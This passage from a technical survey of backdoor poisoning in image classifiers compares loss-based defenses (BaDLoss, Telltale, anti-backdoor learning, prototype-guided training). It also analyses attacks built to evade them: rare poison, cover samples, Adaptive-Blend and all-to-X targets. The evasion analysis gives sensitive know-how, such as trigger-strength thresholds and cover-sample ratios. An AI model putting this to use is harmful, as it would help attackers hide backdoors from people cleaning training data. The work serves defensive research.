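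If 8% of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, a defense that discards 20,000 removes at most 4,000 poisoned pictures and at least 16,000 clean ones, which is more than a third of the clean data. Its precision is therefore at most 20%. Discarding 10%, or 5,000 pictures, would remove all the poison if the ranking were perfect. In practice, it left an average attack success rate of 82%, about the same as with no defense.

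Clean accuracy in the joint run fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. It fell further when each attack was alone in the training set, from an average of 91.9% to 85.1%. Alex and colleagues suggest that a defender could adjust the discard rate to the expected amount of poison, but a defender rarely knows that amount. They chose a discard rate of 40% by comparing attack success rates on CIFAR-10, which requires knowing the triggers, and then used it on the other datasets without tuning.

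### Several attacks at once

Large datasets collected from the web could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues found that a network can learn all the attacks together while losing less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. One attack can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% alongside the others. The 2024 preprint suggests that the patch attack, which used the same corner, trained the network to attend to that corner.

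Simultaneous attacks are particularly hard for defenses that isolate the examples with the lowest loss, because examples from the attack that the network has learned best can fill the isolated set. In the joint run on CIFAR-10, isolation by low loss reduced Narcissus to 5% and the frequency attack to 15%, but left the patch, both blends, the single pixel and the sinusoid at 63% or more. The two attacks it caught were the ones whose loss ended below the clean loss.

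The next table gives clean accuracy and average attack success for some of the defenses. Alex and colleagues found the unlearning stage of anti-backdoor learning unstable, so for a fairer comparison they changed the method to discard the 15% of pictures with the lowest loss and retrain.

| Defense | Share discarded | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
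|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.76% | 81.12% | 97.09% | 89.24% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, modified | 15% | 90.73% | 63.87% | 97.13% | 86.20% |
| Spectral signatures | 15% | 90.82% | 46.36% | 96.56% | 80.79% |
| CBD | 0% | 70.84% | 15.06% | 71.98% | 9.66% |
| BaDLoss | 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% | 97.59% | 35.94% |
| BaDLoss | 40% | 88.43% | 7.98% | 94.75% | 10.29% |

Much of BaDLoss's advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from discarding more pictures. When it discarded 20%, it did only slightly better than isolation by low loss did with 15%, and worse than spectral signatures. The paper doesn't test those two methods with 40% also discarded. Trajectories were clearly more informative on GTSRB, where BaDLoss beat both methods even when it discarded only 10%, leaving an average attack success rate of 48%.

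The paper's main comparison is with the average of the other defenses, which the published version gives as 63.44% on CIFAR-10 and 74.83% on GTSRB across eight defenses. The preprint gave 64.48% and 84.28%, but those averages count the undefended network as a defense. The 7.98% figure for BaDLoss is also uncertain, because the published paper elsewhere gives 11.35% for the same setting, mainly because the random blend succeeds 30% of the time there instead of 6%.

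The sinusoid was hard to remove in most tests. With the defense, it still succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% without a defense. On Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training pictures, the sinusoid succeeded 53% of the time and the patch succeeded 36% of the time. Alex and colleagues suspect that loss trajectories are noisier on small datasets. Simultaneous attacks also add noise by causing sudden spikes in the average loss, so the defense ignores any epoch when the average is more than double its recent level.

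They also tested five simultaneous attacks on all 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, with only 0.28% of them poisoned. BaDLoss reduced average attack success from 88.6% to 15.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 58.0% to 54.5%. With a discard rate of 40%, it removed about 480,000 pictures, of which at most 3,400 were poisoned. Storing the losses for 15 epochs takes only 72 megabytes.

### The spectrum of late losses

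Telltale, the defense of Gao, Peng and colleagues, also uses whole trajectories but needs no trusted pictures. It is meant for companies that collect data from many contributors and want to clean it once before selling it. The network first trains in the ordinary way, for example for 120 epochs. Telltale then takes four steps:

1. It drops all the losses from before the point where the validation loss levels off. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, this left epochs 93 to 120.
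2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, turns each remaining trajectory into a shorter list of numbers.
3. A Fourier transform converts this list into a spectrum.
4. A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups pictures with similar spectra and separates the poisoned pictures from the main group.

DBSCAN doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance, which matters because most datasets contain no poison. When Gao, Peng and colleagues used k-means with two groups instead, it wrongly flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

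The first step discards the epochs that anti-backdoor learning relies on, yet it improved the results. With full trajectories, Telltale found 90.2% of the BadNets pictures and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. With only the late epochs, it found 99.9% and wrongly flagged 0.17%. Poisoned and clean losses apparently still fluctuate differently after the average loss has settled.

The best epochs for separating poisoned from clean examples by their loss may depend on the type of data. *LoSplit* (2025) defends networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network. In these graphs, the early drop in loss spreads from poisoned nodes to nearby clean ones, so the losses of the two groups overlap. The defense therefore selects the epochs in which those losses differ most.

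#### What the Fourier transform adds

The Fourier transform rewrites a list of $N$ numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ as a sum of waves:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

The amplitude of $X_k$ is the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over the list, and its phase is the wave's starting point. The transform by itself can't make two groups easier to separate, because it preserves distances apart from a constant factor:

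$$\sum_k |X_k - Y_k|^2 = N \sum_n |x_n - y_n|^2$$

Any gain must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate coordinates. For example, two trajectories with the same fluctuations a few epochs apart can have nearly equal amplitudes even though their losses differ at every epoch. But Telltale transforms the autoencoder's output, whose numbers probably don't correspond to successive epochs, so it is unclear what the frequencies represent.

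When the researchers removed the transform, Telltale found only 83% of the poison and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean pictures. DBSCAN groups pictures that lie within a set radius of each other, and removing the transform changes the scale of the distances. If the researchers kept the radius at 5, part of the decline may come from a badly fitting radius rather than from the loss of the transform itself.

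#### Detection rates

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10. ISSBA adds a different invisible pattern to each picture. Adaptive Blend is a version of Blend designed to evade detection. The precision is calculated from the other figures.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Recall | Clean pictures flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 99.90% | 0.17% | 86% |
| Blend | 500 | 99.75% | 0.14% | 88% |
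| WaNet | 2,500 | 97.32% | 0.22% | 96% |
| ISSBA | 500 | 97.20% | 0.23% | 81% |
| Partial backdoor | 500 | 97.35% | 0.31% | 76% |
| Narcissus | 25 | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7% |
| Adaptive Blend | 150 | 95.33% | 1.97% | 13% |

Recall was high for every attack, including the two whose poisoned examples had higher loss than clean data. Precision was low when poison was rare. Under Narcissus, Telltale flagged about 305 clean pictures along with 24 poisoned ones. Removing 305 of 50,000 pictures does little harm to a network, but a company trying to identify malicious contributors would suspect many innocent ones. On CIFAR-10 without any poison, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the pictures, or about 620.

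Gao, Peng and colleagues report how many poisoned pictures they found, but not how well an attack works after retraining on the pictures that remain. For most attacks in the table, few of those are poisoned. Telltale missed 67 WaNet pictures, including 40 that the network didn't assign to the target class. The researchers had needed 2,500 poisoned pictures to make WaNet work well, so 67 are probably too few for it to work well after retraining.

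Loss can be computed for any type of data, so the method isn't limited to pictures. It found 99.4% of poisoned film reviews and 94.7% of poisoned recordings of spoken digits. It also found all the poisoned faces in a dataset for estimating age, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each test used a single simple trigger, such as a misspelled word at the end of a review.

### Rare clean examples

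A method that looks for unusual trajectories will also flag unusual clean pictures. Gao, Peng and colleagues examined the clean pictures that Telltale flagged under WaNet and ISSBA, and found that the trained network misclassified about 59% of them. Those pictures may be mislabeled or ambiguous, so deleting them could help. But they may also be rare and correctly labeled, like the hard clean pictures that ASD is designed to keep.

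Alex and colleagues measured this effect on GTSRB, where some traffic signs are much more common than others. In the joint run, BaDLoss discarded 25.5% of the clean pictures in the most common tenth of classes and 52.5% in the rarest tenth. It discarded 95.1% of the poisoned pictures, so rare clean signs looked less anomalous than poisoned ones. But the defense made the class imbalance worse, shrinking a common class from about 1,300 pictures to 970 and a rare one from 140 to 66. This damage may not show up in overall clean accuracy, which stayed at 94.75%.

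The researchers suspect that losses on rare classes are more erratic because the network has fewer examples of them to learn from. The choice of trusted pictures may also contribute. If the defender draws the 250 at random, a class with 140 pictures will have only about one among them, so the defense compares that class's pictures almost entirely with other kinds of signs. Alex and colleagues suggest including a fixed number from each class, but they did not test this. Telltale flagged only 0.18% of clean pictures on GTSRB under a partial backdoor, although Gao, Peng and colleagues don't break this figure down by class.

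Defenses that compare internal representations instead of loss trajectories can also reduce accuracy more in some classes than in others. *SCR* (2026) tries to reconstruct each picture's representation from those of trusted clean pictures and looks for reconstruction errors that point in a common direction. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it found more than 99.5% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean data. Overall accuracy after retraining was within 0.3 percentage points of an ideal baseline, but some classes lost accuracy. The method also assumes a single target class, so it doesn't yet cover simultaneous attacks with different targets.

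## Rare poisoned examples and correctly labeled trigger images

Some defenses isolate poisoned examples by their low loss early in training. To evade them, an attacker can make the network learn the trigger later, either by poisoning very few images or by also adding the trigger to images that keep their correct labels. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, by Guo, Pintor and colleagues, tests both methods against several defenses.

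### Detection at a poisoning rate of 0.3%

Guo and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with either a patch in the bottom right corner of falsely labeled pictures or a faint high-frequency pattern on correctly labeled pictures of the target class. They poisoned either 5% or 0.3% of the training set (2,500 or 150 pictures on CIFAR-10). For anti-backdoor learning (ABL), they trained a network for 10 epochs and isolated the 5% of pictures with the lowest loss. Progressive isolation (PIPD) started from the same set. The table gives the recall of each defense.

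| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ABL, CIFAR-10 | PIPD, CIFAR-10 | ABL, Imagenette | PIPD, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 2% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Frequency | 5% | 93% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Frequency | 0.3% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the lower poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, ABL isolated 2,500 images, but only about three of the 150 patched images were among them. A random draw of the same size would contain seven or eight. ABL's high recall at the 5% poisoning rate is partly due to the settings, because the isolation rate was also 5%.

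Without a defense, lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% reduced the patch's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 100% to 99%. The frequency trigger's success rate fell more on CIFAR-10, from 99% to 70%, but on Imagenette it fell only from 95% to 93%.

PIPD can still work when 80% of its starting sample is clean, but here the sample from ABL was about 99.9% clean for the patch on CIFAR-10 and about 97% clean on Imagenette.

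When patched pictures were rare, adaptive splitting (ASD) left 88% of them in its clean pool on CIFAR-10, although it had kept them all out when they made up 5% of the training set. In its last stage, ASD trains a copy of the model for one epoch. That copy may be unable to learn the trigger from only 150 pictures, in which case the poisoned pictures look like hard clean ones.

Two other defenses did better in some tests. Decoupled training (DBD), which treats high loss as a sign of poisoning, put at least 98% of the rare patched pictures in its suspicious half on both datasets. Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation (ESTI), a 2025 defense that uses a second model trained on a few trusted pictures, found all of them on CIFAR-10 but none on Imagenette.

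### Where the threshold lies

Guo and colleagues conclude that networks learn clean pictures first when poison is rare, but their detection figures support a weaker claim. The 150 poisoned pictures stay out of the isolated set if their loss is higher than that of the easiest 2,500 clean ones, even if their average loss is well below the clean average. The plotted loss distributions don't establish the stronger claim either, because they compare a strong attack without cover samples to a weak attack with them.

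The evidence is mixed at a poisoning rate of 1%. Li and colleagues reduced the success rate of BadNets to 3%. Zhu and colleagues report that their shortcut learned triggers faster as the poisoning rate rose, but still absorbed most of the backdoor at 1%. But Zhao and Wressnegger saw the loss gap for BadNets disappear at 1%.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report a second test at 0.3% in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 images and used ABL to isolate 500. Under BadNets, 21 of the 500 were poisoned, 14 times as many as a random draw would contain but still far too few for precise unlearning. Under Blend, only two were poisoned, about as many as in a random draw.

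For a simple patch on CIFAR-10, the threshold therefore seems to lie between 0.3% and 1% in some setups and above 1% in others. None of these studies tested the rates in between.

The training before isolation probably matters as much as the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues showed the network 500 poisoned pictures in each of 20 epochs, for 10,000 exposures to the trigger, at a learning rate of 0.1. Guo and colleagues used 150 pictures and 10 epochs, for 1,500 exposures, at a learning rate of 0.01. They state that they followed the official code, but their description of this stage doesn't mention ABL's modified loss. If they left it out, they tested a weaker version of the defense.

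The number of times the network is trained on the trigger can't be the whole explanation. On Imagenette, a rate of 0.3% means about 28 poisoned pictures, so the network was trained on the trigger only about 280 times in 10 epochs, yet ABL found 43% of those pictures. Imagenette's clean pictures may have been harder to learn, or the patch may have been easier.

The linear example with $K$ clean features gives an idea of what else the threshold depends on. Solving its condition for the poisoning rate shows that poisoned examples have the lower loss after the first step if

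$$\frac{m}{N} > \frac{2}{K s^2/a^2 + 4}$$

where $s/a$ is the strength of the trigger relative to the clean content. With 100 features and a trigger twice as strong as the content, the threshold is 0.5%, so the network would learn the trigger first at a poisoning rate of 1% but not at 0.3%. With a trigger only as strong as the content, the threshold is 1.9%. A single threshold for all attacks is therefore unlikely.

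An attack can still succeed below this threshold. As the poisoning rate $r$ falls, the trigger strength needed for success can grow as slowly as $r^{-1/4}$ in the model of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. In the linear example, learning the trigger first requires a strength that grows roughly as $r^{-1/2}$. If an attacker cuts the rate from 5% to 0.3%, the strength needed for success may only double, while the strength needed for the network to learn the trigger first rises about fourfold. A trigger with a strength between these two levels would work without being among the first things the network learns.

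This comparison combines two simplified models, so it shows only that such a range is plausible. Experiments on ordinary networks give the first exponent some support. In the same paper's experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was enough for networks that could learn features than for networks with frozen features, at every poisoning rate tested.

### The conflicting signal from cover samples

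A patched truck that is still labeled "truck" is a cover sample. If the attacker also labels a patched frog "bird", the network is trained to associate the patch with "bird" in one image but not in the other.

In the linear example, suppose the attacker adds $c$ cover samples from the non-target class to the $m$ poisoned examples. Each cover sample has the same content and trigger as a poisoned example but the opposite label, so it pushes the weight on the trigger the opposite way. The $m$ in the trigger term becomes $m - c$, and the poisoned examples have the lower loss only if

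$$s^2 (m - c) > 2a^2 (N - 2m)$$

The next table shows the losses after one step for 5,000 poisoned examples among 50,000, with $a = 1$, $s = 5$ and a step size of 1.

| Cover samples | Clean loss | Poisoned loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2,500 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

With 1,800 cover samples, the gap disappears. With 5,000, the trigger gives no net support to the false label, and the poisoned examples have the same loss as ordinary mislabeled ones. Cover samples from the target class would have the opposite effect, because a bird image with the patch and the label "bird" also teaches the network to associate the patch with "bird".

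With ten classes, the covers push back weakly at first and more strongly later. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the target class on a triggered picture of something else. Each poisoned picture pushes $p$ up with a force of $1 - p$, and each cover sample pushes it down with a force of $p$. An untrained network has $p = 0.1$, so the poisoned pictures dominate. The two forces balance when $m(1-p) = cp$, which gives

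$$p = \frac{m}{m + c} \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned loss} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

With equal numbers of poisoned pictures and covers, the poisoned loss stalls at about 0.69. With twice as many covers, it stalls at 1.10. It can fall further only when the network memorizes the labels of individual pictures, and by then many clean pictures also have a low loss. The loss at which it stalls depends on the ratio of covers to poisoned pictures, not on the poisoning rate, so adding more of both in the same ratio would not bring the poisoned pictures back into the lowest-loss group.

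This calculation assumes that the network recognizes the trigger easily and that nothing except memorization distinguishes a cover sample from a poisoned one.

### From source-specific backdoors to Adaptive-Blend

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) originally used cover samples to make a trigger work on only one class. For example, a sign could make a face recognition system mistake only one particular employee for the chief executive. Poisoning pictures from only that class isn't enough. On GTSRB, 200 poisoned pictures from one class caused the network to misclassify more than half of the triggered pictures from all classes.

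Tang and colleagues poisoned pictures from one chosen class and added correctly labeled pictures from other classes that also carried the trigger. In one test, the poisoned pictures made up 2% of the training data and the correctly labeled trigger pictures only 0.1%. The trigger then worked on 97% of pictures from the chosen class and 12.1% of pictures from other classes. The network's internal representations of triggered pictures also became harder to distinguish from those of clean pictures, which defeated several defenses.

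Qi and colleagues turned this side effect into the main aim. They chose the covers at random, so the network could not fit them by learning a rule about one class. Their Adaptive-Blend attack has three parts:

- The attacker blends the trigger image into 300 CIFAR-10 pictures, gives 150 of them the target label and leaves the labels of the other 150 alone.
- Each of the 300 pictures gets only half of the trigger's 16 pieces, chosen at random, at a blend ratio of 0.15.
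- At test time, the attacker uses the whole trigger at a blend ratio of 0.2.

The stronger trigger at test time restores some of the attack success lost to the covers. When Qi and colleagues used the same trigger in training and at test time, the attack success rate was 52.1%. With the stronger test trigger, it was 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the same attack without covers. The 52.1% rate is close to the 50% that the balance above gives for equal numbers, though other causes could produce a similar figure.

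Qi and colleagues' main test was against defenses that look for poison in the network's internal representations. SPECTRE, the strongest of these, found 96.4% of the pictures poisoned by ordinary Blend but only 6.9% of those poisoned by Adaptive-Blend. It still found 84% when ordinary Blend poisoned only 50 pictures, so rarity alone did not defeat it. However, Qi and colleagues chose how many pictures SPECTRE removed based on the amount of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know.

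Guo and colleagues then showed that Adaptive-Blend also defeats isolation by early loss. ABL and PIPD found 0% of its poisoned pictures at both poisoning rates and on both datasets. At the 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, a random draw would have found about 125 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures, so they were almost absent from the lowest-loss group. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 82% of the time at the 5% rate and 51% at 0.3%.

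The failure at 5% is more informative because ABL had found nearly all of the patch and frequency pictures at that rate. But the covers may not be the only cause, since Adaptive-Blend also uses a fainter and less complete trigger than ordinary Blend, and Guo and colleagues did not test it without covers. Gao, Peng and colleagues' partial backdoor provides some separate evidence that covers matter, because its poisoned pictures often had a high loss even though the trigger was an obvious white square.

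ESTI was again an exception. On CIFAR-10, it found 30% of the Adaptive-Blend images when the poisoning rate was 5% and 99% when the rate was 0.3%. The paper's text nevertheless includes it among the defenses that failed against this attack at both rates.

### The price of too many covers

Covers weaken the backdoor as well as hiding it. Qi and colleagues kept 150 poisoned pictures and varied the number of covers. SPECTRE was tested on the same models:

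| Cover samples | Attack success rate | Poison found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Using more than about 200 covers made the attack less successful but no harder for SPECTRE to detect. An attacker who only wants to avoid early-loss isolation might need fewer, but Qi and colleagues measured ABL's precision only with the standard numbers of covers.

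*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses covers differently. Its trigger is meant to work only on images with a feature unrelated to their class, such as rain on a traffic sign or a smile on a face. For traffic signs, the attacker adds a white square to some training images, gives the rainy ones the target label, and keeps the correct labels on the rest, which serve as covers. On GTSRB, with simulated rain and a poisoning rate of 12% that included the covers, the trigger worked on 98.9% of rainy signs and 1.1% of the others.

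Ma and colleagues also kept poisoned pictures and covers at a combined 8% of GTSRB and varied their ratio from 90:10 to 10:90. As the share of covers rose, the trigger worked less often both on rainy signs and on signs without rain, where the attacker doesn't want it to work. Ma and colleagues recommend equal numbers of each. But because the total was fixed, adding covers also reduced the number of poisoned pictures from about 2,800 to about 310, which may explain some of the lost success. In a separate test with a total of 1%, split equally, the attack success rate was only 72.4%. Qi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of how much the covers themselves weaken the attack.

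None of the eleven defenses that Ma and colleagues tested relies on early loss. They suggest ABL as a precaution for anyone who trains on outside data, but did not test it against their attack. ABL might work better against this attack than against Adaptive-Blend, because rain is a shared pattern that separates the poisoned pictures from the covers. Once the network can recognize rain, it can fit both groups without memorizing them, so the loss on the poisoned pictures won't necessarily stall.

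### Prototype-guided training

Guo and colleagues combine two checks in their defense, prototype-guided robust learning, because they expect each check to fail where the other works. The defender needs ten trusted images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. The network trains on only these images for 5 epochs, then on the full dataset for 50.

The first check compares a picture's label with its content. For each class $j$, the defense averages the network's internal representations of the ten trusted pictures to get a prototype $c_j$. A training picture with representation $s_i$ gets the label of the closest prototype:

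$$\text{predicted label} = \arg\max_j \; c_j \cdot s_i$$

The defense trains the network on a picture only if the class predicted from the prototypes matches the picture's label. If the network has not learned the trigger, a patched frog labeled "bird" lies close to the frog prototype, so the prediction does not match the label and the picture is left out. Early in training, all pictures may lie near the same prototype, so the defense also spreads the predictions roughly evenly over the classes. Without this step, clean accuracy under the patch attack was 16% and the attack success rate was 99%.

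The second check looks for outliers. Every five epochs, the defense measures how close each picture lies to the trusted pictures with the same label and turns the result into a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1. The closest 90% of pictures get a weight of 1. The network then minimizes

$$L = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{matching labels}} w_i\, \ell_i$$

A negative weight makes the network unlearn the picture, but, as in PIPD, only while the network still predicts the picture's label.

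The table gives recall on CIFAR-10 for each check alone and for both together.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Label check | Outlier check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Frequency | 5% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Frequency | 0.3% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 95% | 7% | 86% |

The label check can't catch the frequency attack because that attack's labels are correct. Its failure on the rare patch is more surprising. The check caught only 5% of the 150 patched pictures, but it should have caught most of them if the network had learned frogs and trucks well before the patch. The network apparently learned the patch early enough to place those pictures near the target class. Under this training procedure, at least, a low poisoning rate did not ensure that the network learned the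 clean pictures first. The network may learn rare patched pictures after the easiest clean ones, which is enough to defeat ABL, but before many of the harder ones.

The outlier check failed only on Adaptive-Blend at 0.3%. At 5%, it found nearly all of the poison despite the covers. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that their attacks became much easier to detect from internal representations as the number of poisoned pictures approached 1,000. The covers hid the poison from the early-loss defenses at both rates.

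With both checks, the attack success rate was below 2% and clean accuracy was above 90% in every test on the two datasets. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 hours without a defense. The combined method wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it flagged about 1,000 to 1,500 clean pictures and at most 150 poisoned ones, but losing the clean ones did little damage.

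The main drawback is the need for trusted pictures. When Guo and colleagues used one per class instead of ten, the patch attack still succeeded only 1% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. Ten per class is easy to collect for CIFAR-10, but a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 10,000 pictures.

### An attacker who knows the defense

Guo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows their algorithm, the training data and the network's design. Such an attacker could keep the labels correct to pass the label check and use covers to pass the outlier check. They tried this by adding covers to the frequency attack. Even without a defense, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 2% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and from 69% to 2% at 0.3%.

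A likely reason is that all the poisoned pictures in a clean-label attack show the target class, so only the covers combine the trigger with other classes, such as frogs or trucks. Training on their correct labels teaches the network to ignore the trigger on the kinds of pictures where the attacker wants to use it.

The researchers then trained a generator to produce triggers that move any image's representation close to the target class, repeatedly running the defense to see what it would let through. This attack succeeded against the defended network 66% of the time with 5% poison, but also 64% of the time with no poison in the training set. The generated pattern was mainly an adversarial perturbation, which fools a network even if it has no backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether an informed attacker could get a real backdoor past both checks.

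## Attacks that make the trigger harder to learn

Cover samples slow the learning of a trigger by contradicting the poisoned examples. An attacker can also slow learning by making the trigger's target label depend on the rest of the picture. In the basic attack, the attacker labels every picture with the patch "bird". If the attacker instead labels cats with the patch "truck" and ships with the patch "dog", the network has to tell cats from ships before the patch helps much in predicting the label.

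### One trigger with several target classes

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* examines attacks of this kind. The attacker sorts the classes into X groups and assigns each group its own target class, using the same trigger for all of them. X = 1 is the ordinary attack. When X equals the number of classes, every class has a different target, such as the next class on the list. One of the paper's two-target attacks on CIFAR-10 makes the model classify cats, dogs and frogs as trucks, and everything else as dogs, when the trigger is present.

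The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. The loss on poisoned examples dropped rapidly in the early epochs only when X was 1. The gap between the poisoned and clean losses shrank as X grew, and at X = 10 the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the network recognizes the trigger but nothing else in the picture, and the poisoned pictures are spread evenly over the X targets. The best it can do is give each target a probability of 1/X, so the poisoned loss is

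$$\ell = \ln X$$

This value is zero with one target and 2.30 with ten, the same as for a network that has learned nothing. The table compares these values with the attack success rate that remained after the victim-and-beneficiary defense, which relies on a network becoming confident about poisoned pictures early.

| Target classes | Loss from knowing only the trigger | Attack success after the defense |
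|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 58.9% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 85.4% |

To get below ln X, the network has to work out which group the picture belongs to. Let $q_k$ be the probability that it would give to class $k$ if the trigger were absent, and let $S$ be the group that contains the true class. If the network has learned the attacker's rule perfectly and applies it to these probabilities, the two losses are

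$$\text{clean: } -\ln q_{\text{true}} \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: } -\ln \sum_{k \in S} q_k$$

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The clean loss is 0.69. In the two-target attack above, cats, dogs and frogs all become trucks, so confusing them doesn't add to the poisoned loss, which is only 0.11. With ten targets, each group contains a single class, so the poisoned loss can at best equal the clean loss, and it will be higher while the network is still learning the rule, as the recorded curves show.

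A linear classifier can't learn such a rule, because a trigger that adds the same pattern to every picture adds a fixed amount to each class's score. To turn dogs into trucks, the trigger must raise the truck score more than the dog score, and to turn trucks into dogs it must do the reverse, so it can't do both. Any attack that moves every class to a different one contains a loop like this, possibly through more than two classes. A network therefore has to combine the trigger with the picture's content in its nonlinear layers, whereas an attack with a single target class only requires it to raise that class's score.

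Having several targets is not enough, because if an attacker uses a separate trigger for each one, every trigger again has one fixed target. The researchers compared the two designs against a defense that looks for predictions that stay the same when it amplifies the network's internal signals. With ten targets, the single trigger still succeeded 72.5% of the time, while separate triggers stayed below 40% for every number of targets tested. That defense doesn't use early loss, so the comparison is only weak evidence about learning speed.

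### The cost of extra targets

A more complicated rule takes more examples to learn. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, which is 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack without any defense succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, less than 72% with two, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. With ten targets, the network has only about ten pictures for learning each part of the rule.

Adding more poison can raise attack success only so far. The trigger can send a cat to the right target only if the network recognizes the cat, or at least its group, so the attack can't succeed much more often than the network gets that task right. The clean network in this study was 91.7% accurate, and the poisoned network's ordinary accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that.

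Earlier all-to-X attacks assigned targets at random or in a cycle. The researchers instead grouped similar classes and chose a target for each group that looks very different from it. With five targets and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, this raised attack success from 50.7% to 73.0%. The next table gives the average gain across several poisoning rates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Few targets | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes |
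|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 (5) | 5.8 (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (10) | 17.5 (50) | 5.7 (100) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 (20) | 14.0 (100) | 6.4 (200) |

The Tiny-ImageNet averages leave out a poisoning rate of 0.5%, at which neither version of the attack worked.

Most of the gain comes from the grouping. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, using random groups reduced the gain by 23.8 percentage points, while using random targets reduced it by only 0.8. This fits the formula for the poisoned loss, since confusing two classes doesn't increase the loss if they share a target. When every class is its own group, there is no grouping to improve, and the gains are small.

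The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. In experiments that measured class similarity with one network and attacked another, changing the type of network or the training method altered attack success by at most 3.3 percentage points. The choice of trigger matters more. Patches worked better than patterns covering the whole picture, probably because a patch leaves the pictured object visible.

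Even with well-chosen groups, attacking more targets requires more poison. With five targets, the attack needed a poisoning rate of 1% to reach 87.7%, while an attack with a single target needed only 0.2%.

### Conflicting results for anti-backdoor learning

The all-to-X paper describes anti-backdoor learning as ineffective against these attacks at a 5% poisoning rate. Its results at lower rates are harder to explain with early loss. The table shows the improved attack's success on CIFAR-10 after the defense.

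| Poisoning rate | 2 targets | 8 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.4% | 51.4% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 0.6% | 77.1% | 62.6% | 61.7% |

The defense worked best against attacks that combined rare poison with extra targets, though both should make isolation harder. One reason is that the attack is also weaker in those conditions when there is no defense. But with two targets and 0.2% poison, even the cruder version of the attack worked most of the time without a defense. Perhaps a backdoor learned from 100 pictures is so fragile that unlearning any 500 pictures destroys it. The tables don't include the number of poisoned pictures in the isolated set or the clean accuracy after the defense, both of which would help settle this.

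Gao and colleagues, who developed adaptive splitting (ASD), got a very different result when they added the Dynamic attack's triggers to CIFAR-10 images and relabeled each of those images as the next class. Anti-backdoor learning reduced the attack success rate from 89.6% to 2.7%.

The two studies set up the defense differently. Gao and colleagues tried six loss thresholds and kept the best result, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. They also unlearned the isolated pictures at five times the learning rate used in the all-to-X study. A lower rate may leave a backdoor in place even when the defense isolates the right pictures, so the all-to-X attack success rates don't necessarily show that isolation failed. In Gao and colleagues' test, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, probably because the defense unlearned many clean pictures along with the poisoned ones. The loss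 curves are therefore better evidence than the success rates after the defense that extra targets close the gap.

Raising the poisoned loss above the clean loss also makes the attack vulnerable to defenses that detect poisoned examples by their high loss. In the same test by Gao and colleagues, decoupled training (DBD) reduced attack success to 0.2%, and ASD reduced it to 3.6%. A network that recognizes frogs gives a frog labeled "horse" a high loss whether the attacker uses one target class or ten.

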